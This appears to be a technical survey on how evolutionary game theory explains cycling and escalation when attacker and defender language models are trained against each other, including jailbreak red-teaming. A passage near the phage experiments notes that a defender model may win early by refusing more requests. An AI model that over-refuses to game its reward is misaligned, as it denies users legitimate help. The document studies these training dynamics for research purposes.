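A strategy loses payoff when it is more common than in the reference and gains payoff when it is less common. With equal shares as the reference, the equation for attack A becomes u′ = 0.6 − 1.1y − αu, where the last term acts like friction. Perolat and colleagues prove that in zero-sum games the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new rest point and the current strategies then falls exponentially.

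When the reference gives every strategy an equal share, the new rest point is a quantal response equilibrium. At this point, each side maximises its average payoff plus α times its entropy, which measures how evenly it spreads its choices. The better of two strategies is more common, but the worse one never disappears. In the example, the rest point approaches the Nash equilibrium as α shrinks to zero.

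The table shows the trade-off between stability and accuracy. The last column is the sum of what attackers and defenders could each gain by switching to their best response, in percentage points of attack success. It is zero at a Nash equilibrium.

| Strength of the pull (α) | Shares of attack A and guard 1 at rest | Time for a small orbit to halve | Combined gain from switching |
|---|---|---|---|
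| 0 | 36%, 55% | Never | 0 |
| 0.05 | 38%, 57% | 14 | 1.5 |
| 0.2 | 43%, 59% | 3.5 | 5.4 |
| 1 | 50%, 54% | 0.7 | 7.4 |

A pull of 0.05 has almost the same effect as a mutation rate of 0.05, because the two pulls are nearly equal when the shares are near one half. A pull of 1 stops the cycling almost immediately, but the attackers then use A half the time, and a defender population that switched entirely to guard 1 would limit them to about 35%.

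The size of this drawback also depends on the reference mixture. Equal shares happen to be fairly close to the equilibrium in this example. With a strong pull towards a mixture with almost no guard 1, the cycle would settle just as quickly, but at a point where attack A succeeds much more often.

Forgetting adds the same friction term. If learners gradually discount old payoffs, their log odds decay towards zero. *Coupled Replicator Equations* shows that this makes the system lose energy, although limit cycles (closed orbits that attract nearby ones) and chaos can still remain in general games. Convergence is therefore guaranteed only if the payoffs are zero-sum or close to it, and many attacker-defender rewards are not.

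### Friction against finite steps

Finite steps push the populations outwards while the pull draws them inwards, so what happens in training depends on which is stronger. Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria*, analyse a discrete rule with both, called magnetic mirror descent. For equal reference shares, its update in the example is

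new log odds = (old log odds + ε × payoff lead) ÷ (1 + αε)

The numerator is the ordinary multiplicative weights update, and the denominator shrinks the result. With a step size of 1, the numerator multiplies the distance from the rest point by about 1.034, so the orbit shrinks only if α exceeds about 0.034. At α = 0.05, the distance halves roughly every 46 steps, compared with every 14 time units in the continuous version. With smaller steps, a smaller α is enough, such as 0.0035 at a step size of 0.1.

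Sokota and colleagues prove that the rule converges exponentially fast when the step size is at most α/L², where α is the strength of the pull and L bounds how strongly one side's payoffs respond to changes in the other's strategy. With α = 0.05 and L = 0.8, the largest payoff in the table, the limit is about 0.08. In the example, the rule still converges near the rest point with much larger steps, so the condition is sufficient but far from necessary.

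They also tested the rule on games taken from the board game Diplomacy, with up to 50 moves per side, and on small versions of poker and other games with hidden information. It converged to quantal response equilibria, as the theory predicts. At approximating Nash equilibria, it was competitive with counterfactual regret minimisation, a standard method for solving such games that relies on averaging.

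In experiments with neural networks, Perolat and colleagues started with a strong pull and weakened it during training. On Leduc poker, a simplified poker game, they got their best result by ending with a pull of 0.05, which left the players a combined gain from switching of 0.10, compared with 0.12 for an earlier method, neural fictitious self-play. With very weak pulls, the algorithm could diverge. This fits the threshold in the example, though neural networks can also diverge for other reasons.

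### Removing the bias

A developer can reach the exact equilibrium without making the pull vanishingly weak. Perolat and colleagues let the populations settle, use the point where they settle as the new reference, and repeat. They prove that in zero-sum games whose equilibria are all interior, these rest points converge to a Nash equilibrium.

In the example, a pull of 0.05 towards equal shares first leads to about (0.376, 0.568). Using that point as the reference leads to about (0.360, 0.549), and the combined gain from switching drops from 1.5 to 0.3 percentage points. The pull is just as strong, but it is now towards a mixture much closer to the right one. This takes time, because the populations need to settle, at least approximately, before each change of reference.

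*Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) used this procedure, called regularised Nash dynamics, at a much larger scale. Its system, DeepNash, adds the penalty to the reward, applies replicator dynamics until the policy settles, updates the reference, and repeats. DeepNash learned from scratch to play Stratego, a board game in which players hide the identity of their pieces, and reached the level of human experts. So the penalty can shrink cycles in large neural networks as well as in two-by-two games, at least when the rules and the list of moves stay fixed.

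### Looking ahead

An update can also shrink the cycle by anticipating the opponent's next change. An optimistic update assumes that the latest change in payoffs will happen again, so in place of the current lead it uses

2 × current lead − previous lead

Suppose guard 1 has been spreading. An ordinary attacker population responds to the guards it has just met, while an optimistic one responds to the slightly larger share of guard 1 predicted for the next encounter. The optimistic population therefore changes direction earlier and overshoots less.

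With a step size of 1 in the example, optimistic updates on both sides multiply the distance from equilibrium by about 0.962 per step and halve it in about 18 steps. These updates have no reference mixture, so the populations settle at the true equilibrium. Daskalakis and Panageas (2018), in *Last-Iterate Convergence*, prove that under an optimistic form of multiplicative weights the strategies themselves converge, not only their average. *Forward Looking Best-Response Multiplicative Weights Update Methods for Bilinear Zero-sum Games* (2021) proves a similar result for another look-ahead rule. When the equilibrium is unique, the divergence from it falls at every step until play is close to equilibrium, and then the strategies converge.

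Both sides need to look ahead for the cycle to shrink. If only the attackers in the example do so, the orbit still grows by about 0.3% per step. Sato and colleagues argue that players have an incentive to look ahead, because even crude extrapolation lets them exploit an opponent whose learning follows a regular cycle. They conjecture that if both sides learn in sufficiently sophisticated ways, the result is either equilibrium or chaos, since neither outcome leaves a pattern to exploit.

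These convergence results concern games in which average payoffs depend linearly on each side's shares. A neural network's payoff depends on its weights in a far more complicated way. Cheung and Piliouras warn that in such problems optimistic methods can stabilise points that are not solutions of the game, so training can stop changing the models without having reached an equilibrium.

### Random noise

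Chance also pushes the populations outwards. Engel and Piliouras add continuous random shocks to the payoffs in the replicator equation. The resulting random steps go both up and down the bowl, but its sides get steeper higher up, so the upward steps gain more height than the downward steps lose.

Any noise, however weak, provably leads the populations to spend almost all their time near pure strategies. When the original game has an interior equilibrium, the process visits all the corners, the states in which each population plays a single pure strategy. This happens even in matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. The only equilibrium of that game is for both players to choose at random.

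Finite populations add their own noise because some strategies spread by luck. Mutation brings back any strategy that luck eliminates, so the cycle continues irregularly. Suppose there are 1,000 attackers and 1,000 defenders, each copies another member of its population about once per time unit with a slight preference for success, and mutation occurs at the earlier rate of 0.05. The strategy shares then typically wander about 7 percentage points from the rest point, or about 2 points in populations of 10,000. They still tend to circle the rest point about once every 24 time units. Persistent waves in a training log may therefore come from a stable system that noise keeps disturbing.

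People show similar behaviour in laboratory experiments. In *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, Wang, Xu and Zhou (2014) had randomly paired players play the game repeatedly and observed persistent cycles in the group's choices, whereas Nash equilibrium predicts independent random play.

*An experimental investigation of evolutionary dynamics in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game* varied how much a win paid relative to a tie, in groups of 12 people who played 100 rounds. The Nash equilibrium is an equal mixture in every case, but evolutionary models predict wider swings when winning pays relatively little. The groups strayed far from the equal mixture more often when winning paid least. This supports the idea that payoffs control the size of the swings, but it doesn't directly test the two-population equations, because each group was a single population playing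 against itself.

### Payoffs that change with play

So far the payoff table has stayed fixed, but rewards in training often change. *Evolutionary Game Theory Squared* (Skoulakis, Fiez and colleagues, 2020) studies payoffs that change in response to the populations' behaviour.

Skoulakis and colleagues take one example from earlier work in biology, in which a population plays rock-paper-scissors in an environment that supplies a resource for each strategy. Heavy use of rock depletes the resource for rock, which lowers rock's payoff, while the resources for less common strategies recover. The paper turns this game with changing payoffs into a larger game with fixed payoffs by treating the environment as an additional player, whose shares are the relative amounts of the resources. The environment's "payoff" from a resource falls as more of the population uses that resource, so the environment's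 shares also follow a replicator equation.

They then prove that if this larger game has an interior equilibrium and is zero-sum after rescaling the players' payoffs, the population and the environment together are Poincaré recurrent. If that equilibrium is unique, the time averages of the strategies converge to it. A weighted sum of Kullback–Leibler divergences stays constant, as in the two-attack example, but the sum now includes the environment, so the population alone may move closer to equilibrium or further away.

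Recurrence can take a long time. Skoulakis and colleagues simulated a network of 64 players and used each player's strategy to set the colour of one pixel in a picture. The picture roughly reappeared within several hundred iterations, but a clearer version took more than 100,000 to appear. A developer could easily mistake such a system for one that never repeats.

This result matters for training methods that reward variety. A bonus for attacks that are currently rare damps the cycle, as the entropy pull does. If the bonus instead depends on how rare an attack is in a long record of past use, it damps the cycle much less, because one more loop barely changes the record. The bonus is then nearly constant within each loop, so it can move the rest point without adding damping.

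The theorem does not cover payoffs that change for outside reasons, such as a developer replacing the judge, and Skoulakis and colleagues leave that case to future work. Their model also fixes the list of strategies, so the environment can change the payoff of a known attack but cannot introduce new attacks.

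## Arms races when traits themselves evolve

Replicator dynamics only change how common existing strategies are, while real evolution also changes the strategies themselves. A rabbit's speed and the shape of a virus's tail fibres vary by degrees, and a small mutation can produce a variant missing from any earlier payoff table. This makes sustained escalation possible, in addition to the cycling and convergence seen in fixed-strategy models.

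### Arms races and the Red Queen

Dawkins and Krebs (1979) gave the standard description of the evolutionary arms race in *Arms races between and within species*. Faster predators put pressure on prey to become faster, which in turn puts pressure on predators. The race may escalate out of control, but Dawkins and Krebs also consider how else such races can turn out. One side may drive the other extinct, one side may reach its optimum and keep the other from reaching its own, both may reach a local optimum, or the race may cycle indefinitely.

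The two sides rarely face equal selection pressure. A fox that loses a chase misses a meal, while a rabbit that loses dies, so selection for speed is stronger in rabbits. Dawkins and Krebs call this the life-dinner principle. With parasites, the attacker usually faces the stronger selection. According to the website Frozen Evolution, an infection generally reduces the host's fitness only in part, whereas a parasite that can't infect anything leaves no offspring.

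Unequal stakes matter less in many attacker-defender systems because the training rule divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation, so multiplying all of the attacker's rewards by ten leaves its updates unchanged. The pressure can still be unequal because a model learns nothing from a group of outputs that all earn the same reward, and one side may get such groups more often than the other.

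Dawkins and Krebs also discuss arms races within a species, such as the conflict between queen and worker ants over how to invest in offspring. These raise special problems because both sides share a gene pool, so a gene that helps in one role may have effects in the other. A single model that both attacks and defends has the same difficulty, because a change to its weights that helps in one role may affect the other.

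An arms race can be intense without either side gaining an advantage. The palaeontologist Leigh Van Valen proposed in 1973 that this is the normal condition of life. According to *Abiotic vs. biotic causes of macroevolution* in the Digital Atlas of Ancient Life, he used the lifespans of 25,000 taxonomic groups to argue that extinction rates within a group stay constant over very long periods. Old lineages seemed as likely to go extinct as young ones, despite having had longer to adapt. His explanation was that a species' competitors and enemies keep adapting too. This is called the Red Queen hypothesis, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place.

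The broad version of the Red Queen hypothesis remains disputed. In *Reining in the Red Queen*, Vermeij and Roopnarine (2013) analysed a simple evolutionary game with three species and found that all three kept adapting in only a very small minority of possible outcomes. The evidence for the hypothesis is better for pairs of species that depend closely on each other, such as parasites and hosts, which are also a closer parallel to an attacker and a defender.

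### From a rare mutant to an equation

Adaptive dynamics is a branch of mathematical biology that turns this story into equations. It proceeds as follows.

1. Start with a resident population whose members all have the same trait value, such as a certain speed, and let its numbers and those of its opponents settle.
2. Introduce a mutant with a slightly different value. It is so rare at first that it doesn't affect its surroundings.
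3. Calculate the mutant's growth rate in the environment that the residents have created. This is its invasion fitness.
4. If the invasion fitness is negative, the mutant dies out. If it is positive, the mutant may still die out by bad luck while it is rare, but otherwise it normally spreads and becomes the new resident.
5. Repeat with the next mutant.

The slope of invasion fitness at the resident's trait value is the selection gradient. A positive gradient favours mutants with slightly higher values, and a negative gradient favours slightly lower ones. Dieckmann and Law (1996), in *The dynamical theory of coevolution*, started from random births, deaths and mutations and derived an equation for the average path of many small replacements:

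rate of change of the trait = ½ × mutation rate × variance of mutations × population size × selection gradient

The factor of ½ appears because about half of all small mutations go in the wrong direction and disappear. The other factors set the speed of evolution, which increases with population size and with the frequency and size of mutations. A population with few mutations evolves slowly even under strong selection.

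The derivation requires mutations to be small, and rare enough that one contest between mutant and resident usually ends before the next begins. *Bifurcation analysis of a prey-predator coevolution model* (Dercole et al., 2003) describes this as a separation of two timescales, in which population sizes change fast while traits stay almost constant, and traits then change slowly.

### An attack that evades and a guard that follows

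An invented example shows how the outcome depends on the speed of adaptation and the penalty for unusual attacks. Attack styles lie on a line, with ordinary language at 0. The attackers currently use style a, and the guard best recognises style d. An attack succeeds with probability 1 − e^(−(a − d)²/2), which is 0 when the two match, 39% when they are 1 apart and 86% when they are 2 apart. An unusual style also carries a penalty of ca²/2 for the attacker, perhaps because it garbles the request.

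A mutant attacker's invasion fitness is its success minus its cost, compared with the same quantity for the resident attackers. Taking the slope at the resident style, and doing the same for the guard, gives

a′ = r[(a − d)e^(−(a − d)²/2) − ca]

d′ = (a − d)e^(−(a − d)²/2)

where r is the speed at which attackers evolve relative to defenders.

Suppose first that unusual styles carry no penalty, so c = 0. If attackers evolve faster than defenders, the gap between them keeps widening and attack success approaches 100%. If defenders evolve faster, they close the gap and attack success falls towards zero.

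When c = 0.5, both sides have a rest point at 0, where the guard matches the attack. If r = 1, a small disturbance halves about every 2.8 time units and the populations settle. If r = 3, the disturbance doubles in the same time. The cost eventually stops the swings from growing, leaving a permanent cycle in which the attackers change style and the guard follows. Unlike the loops of the replicator equation, which can have any size, this cycle draws in populations that start near the rest point.

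The populations switch from settling to cycling at r = 1/(1 − c), which is r = 2 in this case. A higher cost c raises this threshold, so the populations can settle even when attackers evolve faster. If c is 1 or more, they settle however fast the attackers evolve.

The settled state at c = 0.5 is fragile because an attacker that moved away from 0 in either direction would do better against the current guard. The attackers stay at 0 only because the guard follows each small move before they benefit from it. A single jump to a style of about 1.18 would succeed half the time. Small mutations cannot produce that jump, but a language model can change the style of a whole prompt at once.

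Dieckmann, Law and Marrow (1995), in *Evolutionary cycling in predator-prey interactions*, found a similar dependence on speed in a more realistic model, in which the numbers of predators and prey also change. In their model, the predator may go extinct, both species may survive with constant traits, or both may survive while their traits cycle forever. Traits cycle only if predators are neither too efficient nor too inefficient at harvesting prey and the prey evolve fast enough. Prey correspond to attackers in the example above, since in both cases the side that benefits from a mismatch has to evolve quickly. The cycling also continued when Dieckmann and colleagues added random events and let several variants of each species coexist.

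Dercole and colleagues list chaos and two kinds of extinction as outcomes of larger evolutionary models. A population's adaptation can destroy the population itself (evolutionary suicide) or the other population (evolutionary murder). These extinctions don't carry over directly to language models, because a model that loses every game still exists in the next round. The nearest equivalent is a model that stops learning because it always gets the same reward.

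### Specific and general resistance

The outcome also depends on how many opponents one adaptation works against. Biologists have two standard models of this, both developed to explain which parasites can infect which hosts.

In the matching-alleles model, a parasite has to match its host's genotype exactly to escape the immune system, so every parasite is a specialist. In the gene-for-gene model, which comes from studies of crop diseases, a host can carry resistance genes, and a parasite can carry a separate counter-gene to overcome each one. A parasite with all of the counter-genes can infect every host.

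Agrawal and Lively (2002), in *Infection genetics*, showed that the two models are ends of a continuum. The table gives their infection success for hosts with up to two resistance genes, leaving out any reduction in fitness from carrying the genes.

| Parasite | Host without resistance | Host with resistance 1 | Host with resistance 2 | Host with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No counter-gene** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
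| **Counter-gene 1** | a | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Counter-gene 2** | a | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Both counter-genes** | a² | a | a | 1 |

The parameter a measures how closely the system follows the gene-for-gene model. When a = 0, each parasite infects only the host on the diagonal in its row, which is the matching-alleles model. When a = 1, the parasite in the bottom row infects every host fully.

Specific matching favours cycling for the same reason as in the two-attack game. When one host type is common, the parasites that match it spread, so that type declines and rarer ones increase.

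General resistance favours escalation. If resistance genes carry no fitness penalty, a host with more of them is never worse off, and the same is true of a parasite with more counter-genes when a = 1. When Agrawal and Lively simulated this case, resistance spread through the whole host population without cycling. This case corresponds to a guard that is simply better than the alternative.

The cycle can restart even at a = 1 if resistance genes and counter-genes reduce fitness. Suppose nearly all parasites can infect every host. Resistance no longer protects hosts but still reduces their fitness, so they lose it. Parasites then lose their counter-genes, which also reduce fitness and are no longer needed. Resistance becomes useful again and spreads, and then the counter-genes return. In Agrawal and Lively's simulations, the swings were nearly as large as under pure matching when each resistance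 gene reduced fitness by 10% and each counter-gene by 50%.

Even without costs, the system also begins to cycle as soon as a drops below 1, a slight departure from the pure gene-for-gene model. At a = 0.5, the swings were slightly larger than under pure matching. So escalation produces a permanent winner only if resistance is fully general and has no cost. With costs on both sides, the cycles took about twice as long at the gene-for-gene end of the continuum, which makes them easier to miss in a short study.

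Agrawal and Lively studied one path between the two models, while Engelstädter (2015) examined a much wider range of infection tables. When hosts carried two copies of each gene and only one gene affected infection, only versions of matching alleles produced lasting cycles. When two genes affected infection, many tables that fit neither standard model also produced them.

### Bacteria against viruses from the past and future

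Researchers can test these predictions with time-shift experiments, which expose hosts to parasites from other times and are the biological counterpart of cross-play between model checkpoints. In an escalating race, later parasites infect hosts from any period better than earlier parasites do. Under fluctuating selection, which keeps changing direction and so produces cycling, parasites do best against hosts from around their own time or the recent past, and worse against older ones. *Understanding the ecology and evolution of host–parasite interactions across scales* argues that researchers can distinguish the two only by testing against several points in the past.

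Bacteria and phages, the viruses that infect them, suit this method because they reproduce quickly and survive freezing. In 2002 Buckling and Rainey let the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* evolve together with a phage and tested frozen samples from different times against one another. Dennehy (2012) reports in *What Can Phages Tell Us about Host-Pathogen Coevolution?* that the bacteria became resistant to a wider range of phages and the phages became able to infect a wider range of bacteria, as the arms-race model predicts.

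*Greater Phage Genotypic Diversity Constrains Arms-Race Coevolution* gives figures for a similar pattern. Phages from day 4 of the experiment infected bacteria with a probability of 0.05%, those from day 8 with 0.4%, and those from day 12 with 1.5%. Later phages were better at infecting bacteria from every day tested. The increase from day 8 to day 12 was not statistically significant, so the race may already have been slowing.

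Longer experiments suggest that such races slow down. Hall and colleagues studied the same bacterium and phage in *Host-parasite coevolutionary arms races give way to fluctuating selection* (2011), using infection tests and sequences of the phage's tail fibre gene. Escalation was strong at first but weakened over time, while selection for and against particular genotypes continued. *Factors Affecting Phage–Bacteria Coevolution Dynamics*, a 2025 review, describes the same shift in a study that ran for sixty rounds.

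Hall and colleagues attribute the change to the growing fitness disadvantages of being a generalist. Dennehy points out that some populations contained phages that could infect every host, or bacteria that could resist every phage, which counts against the alternative explanation that the populations ran out of useful mutations. The fitness disadvantages of these variants probably kept them from taking over. Poullain, Gandon and colleagues had already investigated the disadvantages of a broad infectivity range in the same system in *The evolution of specificity in evolving and coevolving antagonistic interactions* (2008).

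Changing the environment tests this further, since the drawbacks of evolved traits should matter less where food is plentiful. Lopez Pascua, Hall and colleagues (2014), in *Higher resources decrease fluctuating selection during host–parasite coevolution*, found that more nutrients shifted bacteria and viruses away from fluctuating selection and towards an arms race. Dennehy also describes an experiment that produced fluctuating selection instead of an arms race in soil, where nutrients are scarcer than in laboratory media.

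Some drawbacks of resistance don't show up in the laboratory. The plant pathogen *P. phaseolicola* can resist a phage by losing its pili, the hair-like structures the phage attaches to. The mutants grow as well as the originals in a flask, but Dennehy notes that they would probably fare badly in nature, where the bacteria use pili to hold on to leaves. Likewise, a language model's defence that seems harmless in training may have drawbacks that appear only with real users.

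Many arms races end before a second round. *Bacteria–phage coevolution as a driver of ecological and evolutionary processes* reports that in early experiments, mostly with *E. coli*, coevolution stopped after 0.5 to 1.5 cycles because the bacteria evolved a resistance that the phages could not overcome. A bacterium can become resistant by losing or altering the molecule to which a phage attaches, but the phage then has to gain a new ability, which far fewer mutations can produce. Dennehy cites an estimate by Lenski and Levin that a suitable phage mutant would take more than seven years to appear in one laboratory setup.

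But this advantage is not universal. Dennehy also describes a six-month experiment in which a marine bacterium and its phage went through at least four cycles of adaptation and counter-adaptation. A language model trained as a defender may also have an easy way to become resistant, which is to refuse more requests. If the reward ignores the resulting over-refusal, the defender may win early without having learned to recognise attacks.

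### Forty years of water fleas in a pond

Some ponds preserve a record of decades of coevolution, which is otherwise difficult to observe in nature. In *Host–parasite 'Red Queen' dynamics archived in pond sediment*, Decaestecker, Gaba and colleagues (2007) took two cores of mud from a shallow pond in Belgium. The mud contained dormant eggs of the water flea *Daphnia magna* and spores of a bacterium that infects and castrates it. Each core provided eight 2 cm layers, each covering two to four years. The oldest layer was at most about 39 years old.

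Decaestecker and colleagues hatched the eggs, revived the parasites, and exposed water fleas from each layer to parasites from the layer below (past), the same layer (present) and the layer above (future). Past parasites infected 55% of hosts, present parasites 65% and future parasites 57%. In a pure arms race, future parasites should have infected the most hosts.

Parasites from the same layer as the hosts did better than past ones at 10 of the 13 depths tested and better than future ones at 11. Across both experiments, however, the effect of the time shift was borderline (p = 0.05). It was clear in the first, which used three parasite samples per layer, but absent on average in the second, which used only one. Decaestecker and colleagues suspect that large differences between individual parasites obscured the pattern in the second experiment.

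They also simulated a matching-alleles model and found that the result depends on how many generations each sample combines. With single generations, parasites from the hosts' near future were the most infective because they had had time to adapt to those hosts. After averaging over 11 generations, roughly the number combined in one layer of mud, parasites from the same time as the hosts were the most infective. Averaging over still more generations made the pattern fade. In a similar experiment on model checkpoints, researchers could miss a cycle if the checkpoints are too far apart, or mistake part of a slow cycle for escalation if the checkpoints cover too short a period.

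In the pond, the parasites' ability to infect hosts from their own time fluctuated over the decades without a trend, but they produced more and more spores and reduced the hosts' fertility further. Decaestecker and colleagues suggest that different genes control these traits. A researcher who measured only one of them might have concluded either that nothing was changing or that the parasites were steadily winning.

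Totals can be just as misleading. *Effects of rapid prey evolution on predator-prey cycles* describes experiments in which the number of predators rose and fell while the number of prey stayed almost constant. Edible and inedible prey were cycling out of step, so their sum barely changed. An overall attack success rate could similarly stay almost constant while some classes of attack become more successful and others less.

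Phages on horse chestnut leaves also followed the fluctuating pattern. They were most infective to bacteria from the recent past and less infective to bacteria from four months earlier. Laboratory populations with ample nutrients escalate more often than wild ones. This is a reason for caution about attacker-defender training, because a training run with a simple reward may resemble laboratory conditions, while a deployed model facing many kinds of user may be in conditions closer to the wild.

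### Hypotheses for attacker-defender training

The biology suggests hypotheses about language models, not conclusions, because models may differ from organisms in how new variants arise.

How specific defences are to particular attacks should determine whether attackers and defenders cycle. If a defence against one class of attack weakens the model against another, old attacks should return, as in the two-attack game. Researchers can check for this trade-off before a long run by training separate defenders against individual classes of attack and measuring each defender's resistance to the other classes.

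How far escalation goes should depend on how much resistance to attacks worsens the defender's responses to harmless requests. Resistance should rise quickly while this harm is small, then level off once the reward for further safety no longer outweighs the penalty for added over-refusal or poorer answers. If attacks of some class then become rare, a defender should lose its resistance to them if that resistance worsens its other responses, and keep it much longer if it doesn't. Raising the penalty for over-refusal should therefore make resistance level off sooner and make lost defences more common.

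Whether the defender can settle on a stable strategy should depend on how fast each side adapts relative to the other. Jailbreak attackers gain by differing from what the defender expects, as the prey do in Dieckmann and colleagues' model, so faster attackers should make cycling more likely. Giving the defender more updates per round should help it settle, up to the point where it wins so consistently that the attacker stops learning. This hypothesis has weaker support than the ones about specificity and cost. The evidence for those includes experiments with living populations, while the link between speed and cycling comes mainly from models in which every change is small.

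## From evolving populations to trained networks

The evolutionary predictions depend on the replicator equation, but developers train language models by reinforcement learning. The two update rules can be identical for a very simple policy, but in a real network they differ in ways that affect how quickly lost strategies return and whether learning one defence damages another.

Economists connected reinforcement learning to evolutionary dynamics before the connection mattered for AI. *Learning through reinforcement and replicator dynamics* (Börgers and Sarin, 1997) studies a learner that chooses actions at random and shifts its probabilities according to the payoffs. In the simplest rule of this kind, payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and a payoff of 0.3 moves the chosen action's probability 30% of the way to 1. The other probabilities shrink so that the total stays at 1. Suppose action i has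 probability wᵢ and average payoff rᵢ, and the average payoff over all actions is R. Averaging the gains when the learner chooses i and the losses when it chooses something else gives an expected change in wᵢ of wᵢ(rᵢ − R), which is the replicator equation. Börgers and Sarin show that their learning model converges to replicator dynamics in a continuous-time limit.

### The natural gradient gives the replicator equation

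Modern policies don't adjust probabilities directly. A softmax policy stores a score ηᵢ for each output and converts the scores to probabilities:

wᵢ = e^(ηᵢ) ÷ (the sum of e^(ηⱼ) over all outputs j)

If rᵢ is now the average reward of output i, a small increase in ηᵢ changes the policy's average reward R at the rate wᵢ(rᵢ − R), which is the ordinary gradient's component for ηᵢ.

The natural gradient takes into account that equal changes in the scores don't produce equal changes in behaviour. It limits how much the probabilities can change in one step, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and finds the direction that gains the most reward within that limit. This direction is the ordinary gradient multiplied by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix F. F has wᵢ(1 − wᵢ) on its diagonal and −wᵢwⱼ elsewhere.

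Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, point out that multiplying F by the list of rewards gives

(Fr)ᵢ = wᵢrᵢ − wᵢR = wᵢ(rᵢ − R)

This is the ordinary gradient again. Multiplying by the inverse of F therefore leaves only the rewards, so ηᵢ′ = rᵢ. (Adding the same constant to every score would change nothing.) The growth rate of a probability is the growth rate of its score minus the average over all outputs, so

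wᵢ′ = wᵢ(rᵢ − R)

If the outputs are attacks and y is the defender's current mixture, then rᵢ = (Ay)ᵢ, and this is the attackers' replicator equation. If the defender learns the same way, the two models follow the same closed loops as the two populations.

### Ordinary training revives rare strategies slowly

The natural gradient is expensive to compute for a large network, so most training uses some version of the ordinary gradient. Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, show what this changes. The scores now follow

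ηᵢ′ = wᵢ(rᵢ − R)

and the probabilities follow

wᵢ′ = wᵢ[wᵢ(rᵢ − R) − Σⱼ wⱼ²(rⱼ − R)]

The extra factor of wᵢ appears because the policy learns about an output only when it produces it. An output with a probability of 1% comes up in one attempt in a hundred, so its score rarely changes, whereas the few members of a rare type in a population still reproduce at their full rate.

With two outputs, the share x of the better one grows at a rate of 2x²(1 − x)² times its lead in reward, compared with x(1 − x) times the lead under the replicator equation. The table shows how long an output with a constant lead of 0.3 takes to reach a share of 50%.

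| Starting share | Replicator equation | Ordinary policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 time units | 22 |
| 1% | 15 | 180 |
| 0.1% | 23 | 1,700 |

A defence that has nearly disappeared could therefore take a very long time to return, even after it becomes useful again. Hennes and colleagues demonstrate the problem in a version of matching pennies where the opponent plays heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest, and the learner has a third option that always loses. Regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds under the ordinary gradient, but stays nearly constant under multiplicative weights, the discrete form of the replicator equation.

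The two-attack game still cycles under the ordinary gradient. Its loops remain closed, but a small one takes about 50 time units instead of 24, and loops that pass near the edges slow down much more. The time averages still equal the Nash equilibrium in this game, but only because each side has just two strategies. In a version of rock-paper-scissors with unequal payoffs, Hennes and colleagues found that the average under the ordinary gradient did not converge to the equilibrium.

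The two rules also differ in how they update equally good strategies. Under the replicator equation, if two attacks have the same success rate, the ratio of their shares stays constant. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that under the ordinary gradient, if two attacks are tied for best, the more common one keeps growing relative to the other.

Hennes and colleagues propose a one-line correction, Neural Replicator Dynamics, which skips the step of the gradient calculation that passes through the softmax. When each action has its own score, the method matches the discrete replicator equation exactly. They tested it with small neural networks on three card games, and in some runs they reversed the rewards partway through training. It converged faster than the ordinary gradient in all three games.

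Many attacker-defender systems use GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which grades each output against a group of outputs for the same input. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified version in which answers are either good or bad. If the judge is always right, the share p of bad answers falls at a rate proportional to [p(1 − p)]^1.5. The exponent would be 1 under the replicator equation and 2 under the ordinary gradient. GRPO's exponent lies between the two because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which shrinks as one kind of answer takes over, making the updates larger. This advantage largely disappears when good answers sometimes fail, because the rewards then keep varying. They would also keep varying if an attack worked only some of the time.

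Rad and colleagues' model also predicts that good answers will spread if the judge approves them more often than bad ones, and disappear if it approves them less often. They trained a small language model to write Python code, deliberately corrupted its rewards, and saw accuracy change from rising to falling at about the predicted point. So a replicator-style model can predict the direction of real training, at least when the task stays fixed. But *Beyond Mode-Seeking RL* (2026) cautions that the replicator equation idealises standard policy-gradient updates.

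### A reference model acts like a source of mutants

Developers usually penalise a model for moving too far from a reference model, often a copy saved before the training began. If ρᵢ is the reference model's probability for output i and β is the strength of the penalty, the objective becomes

average reward − β × (Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference model)

*A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* (2025) shows that the natural gradient of this objective gives replicator-like dynamics, with rᵢ − β ln(wᵢ/ρᵢ) in place of each reward rᵢ. The subtracted term is the same penalty that Perolat and colleagues used to shrink the cycles.

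To compare the penalty with mutation, suppose a fraction μ of the population switches strategy per unit of time, and those who switch choose strategy i with probability ρᵢ. This mutation adds μ(ρᵢ/wᵢ − 1) to the growth rate of strategy i, while the penalty adds β ln(ρᵢ/wᵢ) plus a term that is the same for every strategy. When wᵢ is close to ρᵢ, the two effects are almost equal if β = μ, so a penalty for leaving the reference model acts like mutation towards it.

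Mutation and a penalty for departing from the reference model behave very differently once a strategy is rare. In one example, the reference model uses a defence half the time, but the defence's payoff is now 1 lower than that of its only alternative. With a mutation rate of 0.1, the defence keeps a share of about 5%. With a penalty weight of 0.1, its share falls to about 1 in 22,000. Ordinary gradient training further weakens the pull back towards the reference model, because it multiplies the penalty's effect on each output by that output's probability. A reference model therefore preserves old defences much less reliably than mutation would. To get the benefits of mutation, a learning rule may need to include it directly, as *Mutation-Driven Follow the Regularized Leader for Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Games* (2022) does.

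### Training against one attack changes the response to others

The replicator equation assumes that offspring copy their parent's strategy. A network is instead a single policy with shared weights, so an update that changes one response usually changes others.

To describe this, treat each combination of input and output as a separate strategy with its own score. When training pushes on the scores, they change by

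change in ηᵢ = Σⱼ Kᵢⱼ × (the push on ηⱼ)

The coupling Kᵢⱼ measures how much a small weight change that raises ηⱼ also raises ηᵢ. In the replicator equation, every coupling between different strategies is zero. In a network, these couplings can be positive or negative, and they change with the weights. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends this kind of analysis to GRPO, where the model's changing outputs also serve as its training data.

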